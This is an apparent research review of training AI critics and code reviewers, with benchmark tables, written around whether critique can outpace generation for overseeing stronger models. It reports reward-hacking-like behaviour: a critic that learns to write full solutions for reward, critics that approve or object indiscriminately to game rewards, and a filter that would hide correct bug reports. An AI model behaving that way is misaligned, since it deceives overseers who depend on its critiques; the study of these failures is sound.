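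AI tools often review their own work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. At least 248,641 of them had received an AI review. The same product had written and reviewed 208,145, and a different product had reviewed 45,269, with some counted in both groups. These figures don't measure how many bugs the reviews found, and two products can use the same underlying model. But they show that developers mostly aren't having a model from another family do the checking, as the earlier experiments favour.

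### How much effort the reviewer needs

Trębacz and colleagues also measured how recall depends on the amount of reasoning. They took issues in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then limited how much text a new reviewer could produce while looking for them. The new reviewer still found a large share of the serious issues when limited to a small fraction of the text the generator had used to write the code. Extra reasoning mostly reduced false alarms. Recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the limit tightened.

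This supports the idea that finding a bug can take less computation than writing the code. However, the test includes only issues that an AI reviewer had already found, so it leaves out the bugs that such reviewers never find. It therefore probably overstates how many bugs a review that uses little computation would catch in new code.

### Independent tests

Two benchmarks from 2026 test code reviewers from several companies, and they choose their bugs in almost opposite ways.

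In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned problems raised by human reviewers into automatic tests, each of which failed on the original code and passed once the problem was fixed. An AI reviewer then wrote its own comments, a separate coding agent revised the code to address them, and the researchers ran the tests. This method scores a critique by whether it leads to a correction, and developers can also use such scores to train critics. The benchmark contains 184 pull requests and 234 tests.

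| Reviewer | Comments per pull request | Tests passed | Tests passed, behaviour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| PR-Agent (open source) | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% |

The four reviewers together passed 41.5% of the tests. The human comments passed all of them only because Zhang and colleagues had discarded every comment that didn't lead the coding agent to a fix.

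The last column covers the 42 tests that run the code and check its behaviour. The other 192 inspect the source text, and some pass only the particular fix that the human reviewer had in mind. In one case, the human reviewer objected to a 200-character limit on a database field and asked for no limit. Claude Code flagged the same problem but suggested a higher limit or a note in the documentation, so it failed the test. On the behavioural tests, three of the four reviewers passed the same number, and Claude Code no longer leads.

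OpenAI chose precision over recall, and this shows in the number of comments. Claude Code made about 18 comments for every test it passed, while Codex made seven. But most of the remaining comments were not false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had two people examine 92 comments on six pull requests, and they judged 84% to be valid or useful. The AI reviewers had found different problems from the ones human reviewers found.

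A test made only of problems that people found gives people an advantage. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the reverse, using bugs that any human reviewers failed to stop. It traces bugs that users reported in well-known Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them, and tests whether an AI reviewer would have caught them at that point.

The best systems on 174 such pull requests were GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, which caught 33.0% and 33.7% of the known bugs when they also criticised and revised their own reviews. They caught 46% and 49% of the most severe bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1% of the known bugs even though 78% of its comments were useful, so the usefulness of a tool's comments doesn't show how many bugs it misses.

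Finding a third of the bugs is more impressive than it sounds, because they had already been missed once. The figure may be too high, since Pereira and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to remove bugs that a reviewer could not have inferred from the code, which left easier ones. The bugs are also public, so models may have read about them in training. But the figure may also be too low, because the basic version of each reviewer looked only at the changes and made a single attempt, without the repository access that OpenAI found so valuable.

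The grading is uncertain too. Three language models judged whether each comment matched the known bug, and they agreed on which systems were better but not on the exact rates. Three expert developers also labelled 60 comments, often disagreeing with each other, and one of the model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with their majority on 72%. Differences of one or two points between systems are therefore too small to be meaningful, but the difference between 8% and 33% is too large to be explained by grading errors.

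GPT-5.2 was the strongest reviewer that Pereira and colleagues tested, and developers have since released stronger models, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The reasons the two benchmarks differ on what counts as a good review still apply.

### False alarms in everyday use

The benchmarks contain only pull requests with a known problem, as did most of CriticGPT's tests, so they don't show how common false alarms will be when most of the work is sound. Suppose a critic catches a third of serious bugs and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound pull requests. If one pull request in five has a serious bug, 45% of the critic's warnings are real, but if only one in fifty does, 6% are. As generators improve, a smaller share of a critic's warnings will therefore be real unless the critic also gets better at recognising sound work.

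Developers' reactions provide some evidence about real projects. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied developers' replies to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4% of these comments and rejected 56.3%, while the rest led to discussion. They rejected as invalid 35.8% of the comments claiming that the code didn't work properly. When they rejected comments on structure and style, the reason was more often that the team preferred its own way of working.

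These rates cover less than a tenth of CodeRabbit's comments in the projects. Developers may fix the code without replying when they agree with a comment, but have a reason to explain when they disagree, so the rejection rate among all the comments could be much lower. It could also be higher if developers silently ignored most of them.

Other studies measure different reactions and get very different numbers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how many comment threads developers marked as "resolved" in 341 Python projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) measured how much of the replacement code that reviewers suggested went into the project. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones.

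| AI reviewer | Source | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor | Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex | Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the thread as resolved | 54.8% |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| CodeRabbit | Lin and colleagues | A developer accepts it in a reply | 36.4% |
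| Several | *Human-AI Synergy* | The suggested code goes into the project | 16.6% |

Differences in how success is defined seem to explain at least as much of the spread as differences in the quality of the reviewers. Reviewers measured by the same definition also comment on different things. Almost 89% of Codex's resolved comments concerned code that did not work properly, compared with 18% of Copilot's, which dealt more with documentation and alternative approaches. Copilot's higher rate may only mean that its suggestions were easier to accept.

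An unresolved code review thread isn't necessarily a false alarm. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved threads and found that the comment was wrong in 67 of them. In 112, the developers had written the code that way on purpose. In another 114, they had accepted the comment but not marked the thread as resolved. A reviewer that knew the developers' intentions could avoid some of those 112 comments, but even a skilled reviewer can't always infer intentions from the code.

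*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to pull requests after review. Projects merged 45% of the pull requests that only AI tools had commented on, and 68% of those that only people had commented on. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy AI comments, because most comments on the abandoned pull requests contained none of their keywords for serious problems. But they did not measure the comments on the merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. It seems at least as likely that projects merged fewer of the pull requests without human comments because nobody wanted those changes.

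All of these studies rely on developers to recognise a good comment. In a talk about the Codex reviewer, Trębacz said that even the very experienced engineers OpenAI hired to judge its comments found it hard to do so for code they didn't maintain. More than once, she had dismissed a comment on her own code and learned only after an hour's work that it was right. So some of the comments developers reject must describe real bugs.

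Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict which of CodeRabbit's comments developers would reject, and the best reached 76% on a score that combines precision and recall. A tool could use such predictions to reduce false alarms by hiding bad comments before anyone reads them. This would save developers time, but the tool would also learn to hide correct comments about bugs that take an hour to confirm.

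## Can critique be trained ahead of generation?

Training made CriticGPT better at finding bugs than the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Whether this puts critique ahead of generation depends on what critique is compared with.

Suppose a model writes correct programs 40% of the time and finds 30% of the bugs in other programs. After training as a critic, it finds 50%, so it is ahead of models of its size without that training. If it also finds bugs in the work of a larger model that writes correct programs 70% of the time, it is ahead of a stronger generator. If it still writes correct programs only 40% of the time, its critique has improved but its generation has not.

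Each of these can be true without the others. Training might also raise the model's own score to 60 correct programs, and then it would beat untrained models at critique without a wider gap between its two skills. A critic might help a stronger generator only because it has learned how answers are graded on a particular benchmark. The estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more compute to match CriticGPT shows only that CriticGPT is ahead of models without critic training.

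Differential development requires critique to improve while generation stays the same, or at least to improve faster than generation. This is also the hardest of the three to test. In most of the experiments below, researchers freeze the generator, so training does not change it. But the critic is a separate model whose weights do change, and the only way to find out whether its own generation has changed is to give it tasks to solve.

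### Training a critic on test results

Human critiques are expensive, and people miss flaws. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic without them. Their method, CTRL, uses about 18,800 programming problems that come with unit tests. The critic and the generator start from the same open model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, but only the critic is trained.

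Training begins with a warm-up in which the model sees a program's test results and writes a critique of the program. If the program passed, the critique should be short and positive. If it failed completely, the critique should recommend starting again. If it failed in part, the model also gets the error message and the failing test. The researchers then fine-tune the model to write the same critiques without seeing the test results.

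Reinforcement learning follows, in a loop:

1. The generator writes a program.
2. The critic writes several different critiques of that program.
3. The generator revises the program in response to each critique.
4. A computer runs the tests on each revision. The critique gets a reward of 1 if the revision passes them all and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Training makes the critiques that did better than the group's average more likely, and the rest less likely.

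The size of each adjustment depends on

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two critiques out of eight lead to passing revisions, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two successful critiques get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight revisions fail, every critique gets zero and the critic learns nothing from that program. Training requires the tests, but afterwards the critic takes only the problem and the program as input.

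The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. "Fixed" is the share of all problems where one revision made a wrong program right, and "broken" is the share where it made a right program wrong.

| Feedback to the Qwen generator | Solved | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Critic after the warm-up only | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
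| GPT-4o as critic | 10.7% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| Untrained critic that sees the test results | 11.8% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| CTRL critic | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

The trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained one did with them. After five rounds of critique and revision, the generator solved 16.2% of the problems, compared with 9.2% when the critic was an untrained model of the same size. On the two easier programming benchmarks, the trained critic's lead was only about one point after a single revision.

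The two stages seem to have taught the critic different things. The warm-up made it better at labelling programs right or wrong, but its critiques still led the generator to replace over a third of the correct programs with incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the labelling but cut these errors by more than two thirds.

Xie and colleagues also claim that a weaker critic can guide a stronger generator, because the CTRL critic helped GPT-4o. The evidence comes mostly from one benchmark, CodeContests, where GPT-4o solved 20.6% of the problems alone, 21.0% after criticising itself and 23.0% with the CTRL critic. On the other two benchmarks, GPT-4o and the Qwen generator started within two points of each other, so GPT-4o was not clearly the stronger generator. On one of these, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o solved fewer problems with the CTRL critic (33.4%) than with its own critiques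 (34.8%) or those of the untrained Qwen model (35.4%).

### Why a passing revision is a weak reward

The reward in CTRL depends on what the generator does with a critique. The generator may ignore good advice or fix the bug in spite of bad advice. Suppose one critique gives the revision a 30% chance of passing and another gives it 20%. With one revision each, the better critique gets the higher reward 24% of the time, the worse one does 14% of the time, and they tie the remaining 62%. Learning a difference like this takes a lot of revisions. When Xie and colleagues used the standard method of training a second network to predict how valuable each critique is, the predictions were too noisy and training became unstable. Comparing a group of critiques of the same program worked better.

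More data can average out noise, but it can't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found this problem when they trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on school mathematics. With a reward for correct revisions, the critic became too cautious and encouraged the generator to leave its answers alone. They then tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, which made the critic too aggressive. It fixed more wrong answers but did not get better at protecting the right ones.

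A made-up example shows how this can happen. The generator is right 66% of the time, about what Xi and colleagues' small generator scored. When the critic objects, the generator fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 20% of its right ones, and when the critic approves, it changes nothing. The careful critic in the last row approves 90% of right answers and objects to 70% of wrong ones.

| Critic | Average reward for correct revisions | Average reward with the bonus for fixing errors |
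|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.660 | 0.132 |
| Objects to everything | 0.630 | 0.208 |
| Careful | 0.718 | 0.201 |

With the plain reward, the careful critic scores highest, but a critic that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones can raise its score by approving more often. With the bonus, a critic that objects to everything scores higher than the careful one. Neither scheme directly rewards a correct verdict. Xi and colleagues saw the result in training, where the critics got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

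Their remedy is to train verdicts first. In stage one, the critic judges an answer and gets a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with the answer key. No revision takes place, so the generator's luck doesn't matter. In stage two, the reward is

1 if the revision is correct + 0.2 if the verdict is correct − a penalty for drifting away from the stage-one critic.

These are the results on MATH, the harder of the mathematics benchmarks described earlier, with a generator and critic of 3 billion parameters each:

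| Critic | Accuracy after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Reward for revisions only | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Stage one only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The generator was wrong 63.1% of the time here, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right that often. The fine-tuned critic was barely better than this, and the critic with both stages was much better. But even the fine-tuned critic produced 7.3 points of the 11.7-point gain in accuracy, so being prompted to try again may explain a good part of the gain. Xi and colleagues also compared revision with plain repetition, and a majority vote among revised answers worked better than a vote among three times as many unrevised ones.

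The row for revisions only is Xi and colleagues' own version of CTRL. The original CTRL critic was warmed up on test results, which taught it something about verdicts, so it may suffer less from this problem. Training on verdicts alone, with no reward for useful advice, produced about the same accuracy as training on revisions alone. When the researchers told the generator which of its answers were wrong, accuracy with the two-stage critic rose to 53.3%, so bad verdicts had still been lowering it by nearly five points.

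The generator and the critic in these experiments started from the same base model. The results therefore show that the critic outperformed critics of equal size that were cheaper to train, but not whether a critic can stay ahead of a stronger generator.

### Small critics for large agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. A critic can interrupt it partway through, before it uses up its remaining steps after a mistake. Two studies from 2026 trained small critics to do this and paired them with much larger agents.

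In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise coding agents every five or ten steps as the agents tried to fix reported bugs in real Python projects. Each critique names the agent's main error from a list of 12 kinds, such as repeating a failed command, and then recommends a direction in a sentence or two. It must not contain code or commands.

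Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model, wrote critiques of agents' work on 500 training tasks, and the small critics learned to imitate them. The 4B critic then had a second training stage, in which it wrote ten critiques at a time, Opus picked the best and the worst, and training favoured the best. With the better of the two small critics, all six agents solved between 5.6 and 16.0 percentage points more of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified.

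The comparison with an untrained critic says more about what training achieved:

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

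GLM-4.7-Flash had the largest gain overall, but the untrained 4B critic gave it more than half the improvement that the trained one did. The agent handed in a solution in only 36% of its runs when working alone, and in 70% with the untrained critic. Any regular interruption might help an agent like that, especially as the system also told agents to hand in their work when they were running out of steps. GPT-OSS-120B provides better evidence that training the critic helps. It almost always handed something in, and the untrained critic made it worse, while the trained one improved it by 14.4 points.

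I would discount the exact numbers for two reasons. The training tasks came from the same code projects as the benchmark, though not the same bugs. Some of the benchmark's tests are also faulty. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Since runs with and without a critic were scored on the same tests, I expect these faults to obscure the gains more than create them.

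The study can't show that a small model can oversee larger ones using only its own judgment, because the 4B critic's teacher, Opus 4.6, was better than any of the six agents. When Opus 4.6 gave the same kind of advice itself, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the tasks. The 4B critic provided roughly a third of its teacher's benefit. That could still be useful because the small critic is much cheaper to run, but the approach depends on having a stronger model that people already trust.

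In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a critic without a stronger model as teacher. In their method, Caddie, an agent works up to a randomly chosen step, and the critic samples 16 critiques there. The agent then finishes the task once with each critique, and each critique is rewarded according to whether the agent succeeds. Caddie uses no example critiques and has no separate stage for verdicts. Both the critic and the agent it trained with were versions of Qwen3-4B.

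The main test was the question-answering benchmark MuSiQue. In one setting the agent searched 20 supplied passages. The same critic also advised three larger models that it had never worked with:

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 23.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4% | 34.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 45.3% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 34.4% | 51.0% |

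The first row shows the 25.31-point gain that Polezhaev and colleagues emphasise. The larger agents gained between 9 and 13 points. Kimi K3, a leading open model, was a less helpful critic than the trained 4B model for every one of these agents, including itself. This is the best evidence here that a small critic can be ahead of stronger generators without learning from a stronger model.

It is less certain how much of this comes from catching errors. The benchmark counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer almost word for word, and the agents had little room for text. These rules may partly explain Kimi K3's low score when it had all the evidence in reach. A critic that has seen thousands of outcomes could learn when to stop searching and what kind of answer the benchmark accepts, and both would help a stronger model that hasn't had that practice. When the agents searched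 Wikipedia instead, a critic trained for that setting improved two of the three larger models by only 0.8 points, well within the margin of error, though Kimi K3 still gained 6.2 points.

The critic trained on Wikipedia searches also helped modestly with other kinds of task. It raised the average on web research and on two sets of customer-service tasks by 1 to 8 points for both agents tested. The critic trained on supplied passages, however, lowered Qwen3.8-27B's web research score from 48.8% to 44.5%. The agents seem to have needed different advice. The 4B agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence and benefited from being told what to search for, while the 27B agent tended to keep searching and benefited from being told to answer.

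An appendix experiment by Polezhaev and colleagues bears directly on whether critique can keep its lead. They trained the 4B agent on MuSiQue itself, which raised its score without a critic from 21.6% to 49.7%, slightly higher than the untrained agent's score with the critic. The old critic then added only 2 points, while a new critic trained together with the improved agent added nearly 14. So critique could still help after generation had stopped improving, but the old critic had lost most of its usefulness. A developer who wants critique to stay ahead would have to keep retraining the critic as the generator improves. On Wikipedia searches, which neither the agent nor the new critic had trained on, the old critic did at least as well as the new one, so the loss may be largest on tasks the generator has practised.

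### When the critic writes the answer

Polezhaev and colleagues also report where their method fails. When they trained a critic on mathematics problems that a model can solve in one pass, the critic began writing out complete solutions after a few hundred steps, and the generator could copy them. The critic still received rewards, even though it was solving the problems itself.

The reward makes this almost unavoidable. Suppose the critic writes four responses to a half-finished problem, and the generator continues several times from each. Two responses are hints, and the generator succeeds 60% of the time after one and 40% after the other. The other two are complete solutions, one right and one wrong, and the generator copies whichever one it is given.

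| Critic's response | Average reward | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct full solution | 1.0 | +1.39 |
| Better hint | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| Worse hint | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| Wrong full solution | 0.0 | −1.39 |

Training pushes the critic most strongly towards writing correct solutions. No hint can do better than a correct solution that the generator always copies, because any work left to the generator leaves some chance of failure. If the critic always writes the solution and the generator always copies it, training the critic is the same as training a generator.

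Besides undermining transfer to other tasks, this means that a supervisor who can't solve the problem still has to compare two answers and trust one of the models, because a solution doesn't point to a flaw. And in this case critique certainly doesn't improve while generation stays the same, since the critic improves by learning to generate.

Tasks that need searches or other actions make it harder for the critic to supply the answer, because it can't know in advance what a search will return. But it can still happen. Polezhaev and colleagues told their critic not to answer the questions itself, yet in two of their examples of successful advice on web research, the critic tells the agent to return a particular paper title as the final answer. The agent had already found the evidence, so this may have been the right advice, but it is hard to call it criticism.

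Gandhi and colleagues measured how much code an agent copied from its critic, Opus 4.6, on 50 tasks. When Opus could suggest specific code, the agent solved 32 tasks, and in 23 of the 50 it copied more than 30% of its final lines from Opus. When Opus could give only general directions, the agent solved 22 tasks and copied that much in only one. Much of Opus's apparent value as a critic therefore came from its ability to write code. For this reason, the researchers trained their small critics on general directions only, which a 4B model can imitate more reliably than it can write correct code.

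The same incentive existed in CTRL and Critique-RL, where a model can also solve the problems in one pass. Xie and colleagues found that programs changed much more in response to the CTRL critic than in response to self-critique, with an average similarity to the original of 0.31 compared with 0.48. They interpret this as the critic recommending major changes when a program needs them, but the critic may also have been describing a new solution. Critique-RL rewards the critic for correct verdicts, but the critic can earn that reward by solving the problem itself and comparing the answers.

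### Do the two skills rise together?

Comparisons across many models give some evidence against separating critique from generation. *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 15 sets of problems in mathematics, programming, common sense and similar areas. Each model tried to solve the problems, judged a fixed collection of other models' answers, and then tried to correct those answers. Models that were better at solving were also better at judging, and the two scores rose at nearly the same rate. Correction scores tracked solving scores less closely, and most models made the answers worse overall.

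It may be possible to train critique ahead of generation even though the two abilities are correlated across models. The correlation comes from models that differ in size and in every kind of training, and larger models are better at most things. Similarly, people who write well tend to edit well, but an editing course might still improve their editing more than their writing.

Lin and colleagues found exceptions in both directions. Phi-2, a small model trained largely on textbook-style material, solved more problems than Llama-2-13B but was worse at judging. Two 13B models trained specially in critique, Auto-J and UltraCM, scored 65 and 61 at judging, while ordinary models of that size scored between 32 and 48 when given examples to follow. The researchers conclude that critique training works and lifted these small models above GPT-3.5. However, GPT-3.5 scored 70 when asked for a verdict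 with no explanation.

The scoring makes all of these numbers hard to trust. CriticBench combines precision and recall in finding the wrong answers, which make up 51.6% of the collection. A model that called every answer wrong would have a precision of 51.6%, a recall of 100% and a combined score of about 68. With examples in the prompt, only GPT-4 did better than that. Among the other models, a higher score may partly reflect a greater tendency to call answers wrong. This tendency can vary with the prompt, and Vicuna-13B rejected 22% of the answers with one prompt and under 5% with another. Phi-2's poor score could come from calling too few answers wrong. The test also scored only the verdicts, so a model could get full marks without naming a flaw.

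The newer results from *Do Before You Judge* and *Hard2Verify*, described earlier, support different conclusions. But how the two skills vary across models is a separate question from how critique training changes them within one model. The critic that learned to write out solutions is more direct evidence on the second question, and it shows that rewarding critique can end up training generation. It doesn't show that every reward must have this effect. A critic rewarded only for verdicts, or only for flaws that someone confirms, would have less to gain from writing answers.

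### How large a lead has training produced?

The gains below are percentage-point changes in the share of tasks the generator solved. The middle column compares each trained critic with an untrained one of the same size, except for Critique-RL, whose critic is compared with one trained only to imitate example critiques.

| Study | Domain and source of training signal | Lead over a critic of equal size | Gain to stronger generators over no critic |
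|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Competition programming; unit tests | 3.4 after one revision, 7.0 after five | 2.4 after one revision, 4.8 after five |
| Xi and colleagues | MATH; answer keys | 4.4 (3B) and 6.6 (7B) | – |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Bugs in Python projects; Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 to 18.0 (4B) | 5.6 to 16.0 |
| Polezhaev and colleagues | MuSiQue with supplied passages; answer keys | 23.6 | 9.3 to 13.2 |
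| Polezhaev and colleagues | MuSiQue with Wikipedia; answer keys | 5.1 | 0.8 to 6.2 |

There is good evidence that trained critics can outperform untrained models of the same size in programming, mathematics and answering questions with search. The evidence that they can outperform stronger generators is weaker. CTRL's advantage held on one benchmark, *Steer, Don't Solve* relied on a teacher stronger than every agent, and Caddie's larger gains came in a setting where knowing the marking rules may have helped.

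Each of these critics learned from unit tests, an answer key or a stronger model. Even CriticGPT depended on bugs that contractors had planted. In most of these situations, a supervisor already has another way to check the work. A fuzzy task such as alignment research has no answer key for rewarding the critic, and no stronger model exists to teach a critic of the most capable generator.

The leads in the table don't measure whether a model's critique can improve while its generation stays the same, because they count the frozen generator's successes, not the critic's own. Testing this directly would take little extra work. Researchers could give the critic the original tasks before and after its training and compare how many it solves. In the one case where researchers saw how their critic was changing, on mathematics, it was turning into a generator.

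## Does training a critic also produce a better generator?

Several studies have tested how well a model answers questions before and after training it to criticise or judge answers. The researchers mostly treated critique as a means to a better generator. In each study the average generation score rose, although some of the smallest models gained less than a point.

Critic training can improve generation through shared weights or through rewards. When one model both critiques and answers, critique training changes the weights it uses to answer. When the critic is a separate model, its verdicts can serve as the reward for training a generator. A developer can choose not to train any generator on a critic's verdicts, but the effect on shared weights is harder to avoid because it happens while the critic is learning.

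### Learning to answer from critiques

In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers to questions. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, instead showed the model a question with an answer that might be wrong, and trained it to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of that answer. At test time, the model answered questions without writing critiques.

The training set had 50,000 questions from educational websites, about two thirds of them on mathematics. GPT-4o judged 56% of the original answers correct. For comparison, the researchers also trained models to imitate the original answers, answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, or answers that GPT-4o had written itself. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

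| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Imitating the original answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Imitating answers GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Imitating GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Critique training beat the best kind of imitation training by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points, which the paper summarises as 4–10%. Two of the six benchmarks have just 30 and 40 questions, so one question moves the score on either by several points, but the lead is slightly larger when both are excluded.

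The models don't seem to have improved just because they read a lot of text by GPT-4o, a stronger model. The best test of this is in the last two rows of the table, where the teacher and the questions are the same. Critiques by the weaker GPT-4o-mini also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 52.0%, slightly more than GPT-4o's own answers did. Length doesn't explain the critiques' lead either, since training on shorter critiques still gave 55.2%. The critiques helped even though about a fifth of the 50 that the researchers read contained mistakes, such as missing an error or objecting to a correct step.

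So critiques seem to teach a model more mathematics than answers by the same teacher. The improvement may not come from learning to find flaws, though. A critique of a wrong answer often explains how to do the step properly, so the model sees two attempts at the problem and an explanation of where one went wrong. It might learn more from this than from one clean solution, even if it never became good at criticism.

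When Wang, Yue and Chen had their critique-trained models criticise and revise their own answers, the models did worse than when they answered directly. They overlooked real errors and objected to correct solutions. Their ability to critique may still have improved, since a better generator's errors are harder to find. But the result should worry anyone hoping to develop critique first, because the method reliably improves answers and still leaves self-critique unreliable.

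The method also takes little computation. One hour of critique training on eight processors brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to about the level of a model that had used over 140 times as much computation for reinforcement learning. That comparison excludes the cost of GPT-4o's critiques, but a developer who can buy them has a good commercial reason to use critique training to build a generator.

### Critiques without a stronger teacher

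Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, trained small open models that already reason at length before answering, without using a teacher. Each model answered mathematics problems and then criticised its own answers. The researchers used the answer key to discard critiques that reached the wrong conclusion, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal number of the models' own correct answers.

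The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and one of difficult science questions:

| Model | No further training | Own correct answers | Own correct critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

The 7B model gained 2.6 points more from its critiques than from its answers, and the 14B model gained 1.2 points more. These gains are modest, but they can't come from a stronger model's text. On AIME 2024, one of the benchmarks, critiques from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 raised the 7B model's accuracy to 60.2%, the same level it reached with its own critiques.

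The GPT-4o critiques from the earlier study, however, lowered the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 55.6% to 44.8%. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the critiques' short reasoning, which is a poor example for a model that has learned to think for longer. The large gains from *Critique Fine-Tuning* are therefore unlikely to carry over to current reasoning models, at least with that kind of critique.

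Extra practice could still explain part of the gain. When a model successfully criticises a wrong answer, it usually finds the mistake and then works out the right answer. The critique data therefore includes problems that the model failed at first and solved on a second attempt. The comparison data includes only answers that were right the first time, which probably came from easier problems on average. The most useful mixture had two critiques of wrong answers for every critique of a right one, which fits both learning to critique and extra practice as explanations. A better control would train the model on correct second attempts that don't mention the first.

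The researchers also tested whether the 7B model had become a better critic by having it criticise and correct another model's answers to the 30 problems in AIME 2024. Of the original answers, 23.3% were right. This fell to 20.0% after the untrained model's corrections and rose to 33.3% after the critique-trained model's. The improvement may not reflect better critique, because the test can't separate skill at finding flaws from skill at solving the problems. The critique-trained model solves about 60% of the problems when it works alone, so it would have scored higher by ignoring the answers and starting again, and it may have used only some of its problem-solving skill when correcting them.

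A further stage of reinforcement learning again used a stronger model, GPT-4o, which scored the trained model's reflections from 0 to 10, with heavy penalties for inventing an error or confirming a false step. The trained model also received a reward for right answers. The 7B model's average rose from 61.7% to 65.1%. In a separate experiment with a 1.5B model, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked near 49% with both rewards but stalled at 42–44% with either alone. So scoring the reflections improved accuracy beyond what rewarding right answers achieved alone, although this time the scores came from GPT-4o.

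### Judging without being taught what to say

The critiques in both of those studies contained worked mathematics, which a generator can learn from directly. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave its model no such text. Each of its 40,000 examples had an image, a question about the image, two answers, and a label from humans or GPT models marking the better answer. The researchers deleted GPT's explanations from the data so that the model would not simply copy GPT's criteria.

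The model reasoned in text and then named the better answer. Its reward was

0.9 × (1 if the choice matched the label) + 0.1 × (1 if the response had the required format).

Strictly, this trains a discriminator, because the model gets the same reward whether or not its reasoning points out a real flaw. After this training, the model was also better at answering questions about images, charts and videos. The reported average gain of 5.7% is relative, from 54.28 to 57.38 points, and includes two benchmarks that test judging. The table below separates these two from the other 22. Averages that the paper doesn't give are calculated from the individual scores. All the models started from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B and had to reason before answering.

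| Training | Judging | Other visual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 53.7 |
| Reward for format only | 62.6 | 54.0 |
| 40,000 preference labels | 68.1 | 56.4 |
| 70,000 visual tasks with known answers | 57.2 | 56.7 |
| Visual tasks, then preference labels | 64.9 | 57.5 |

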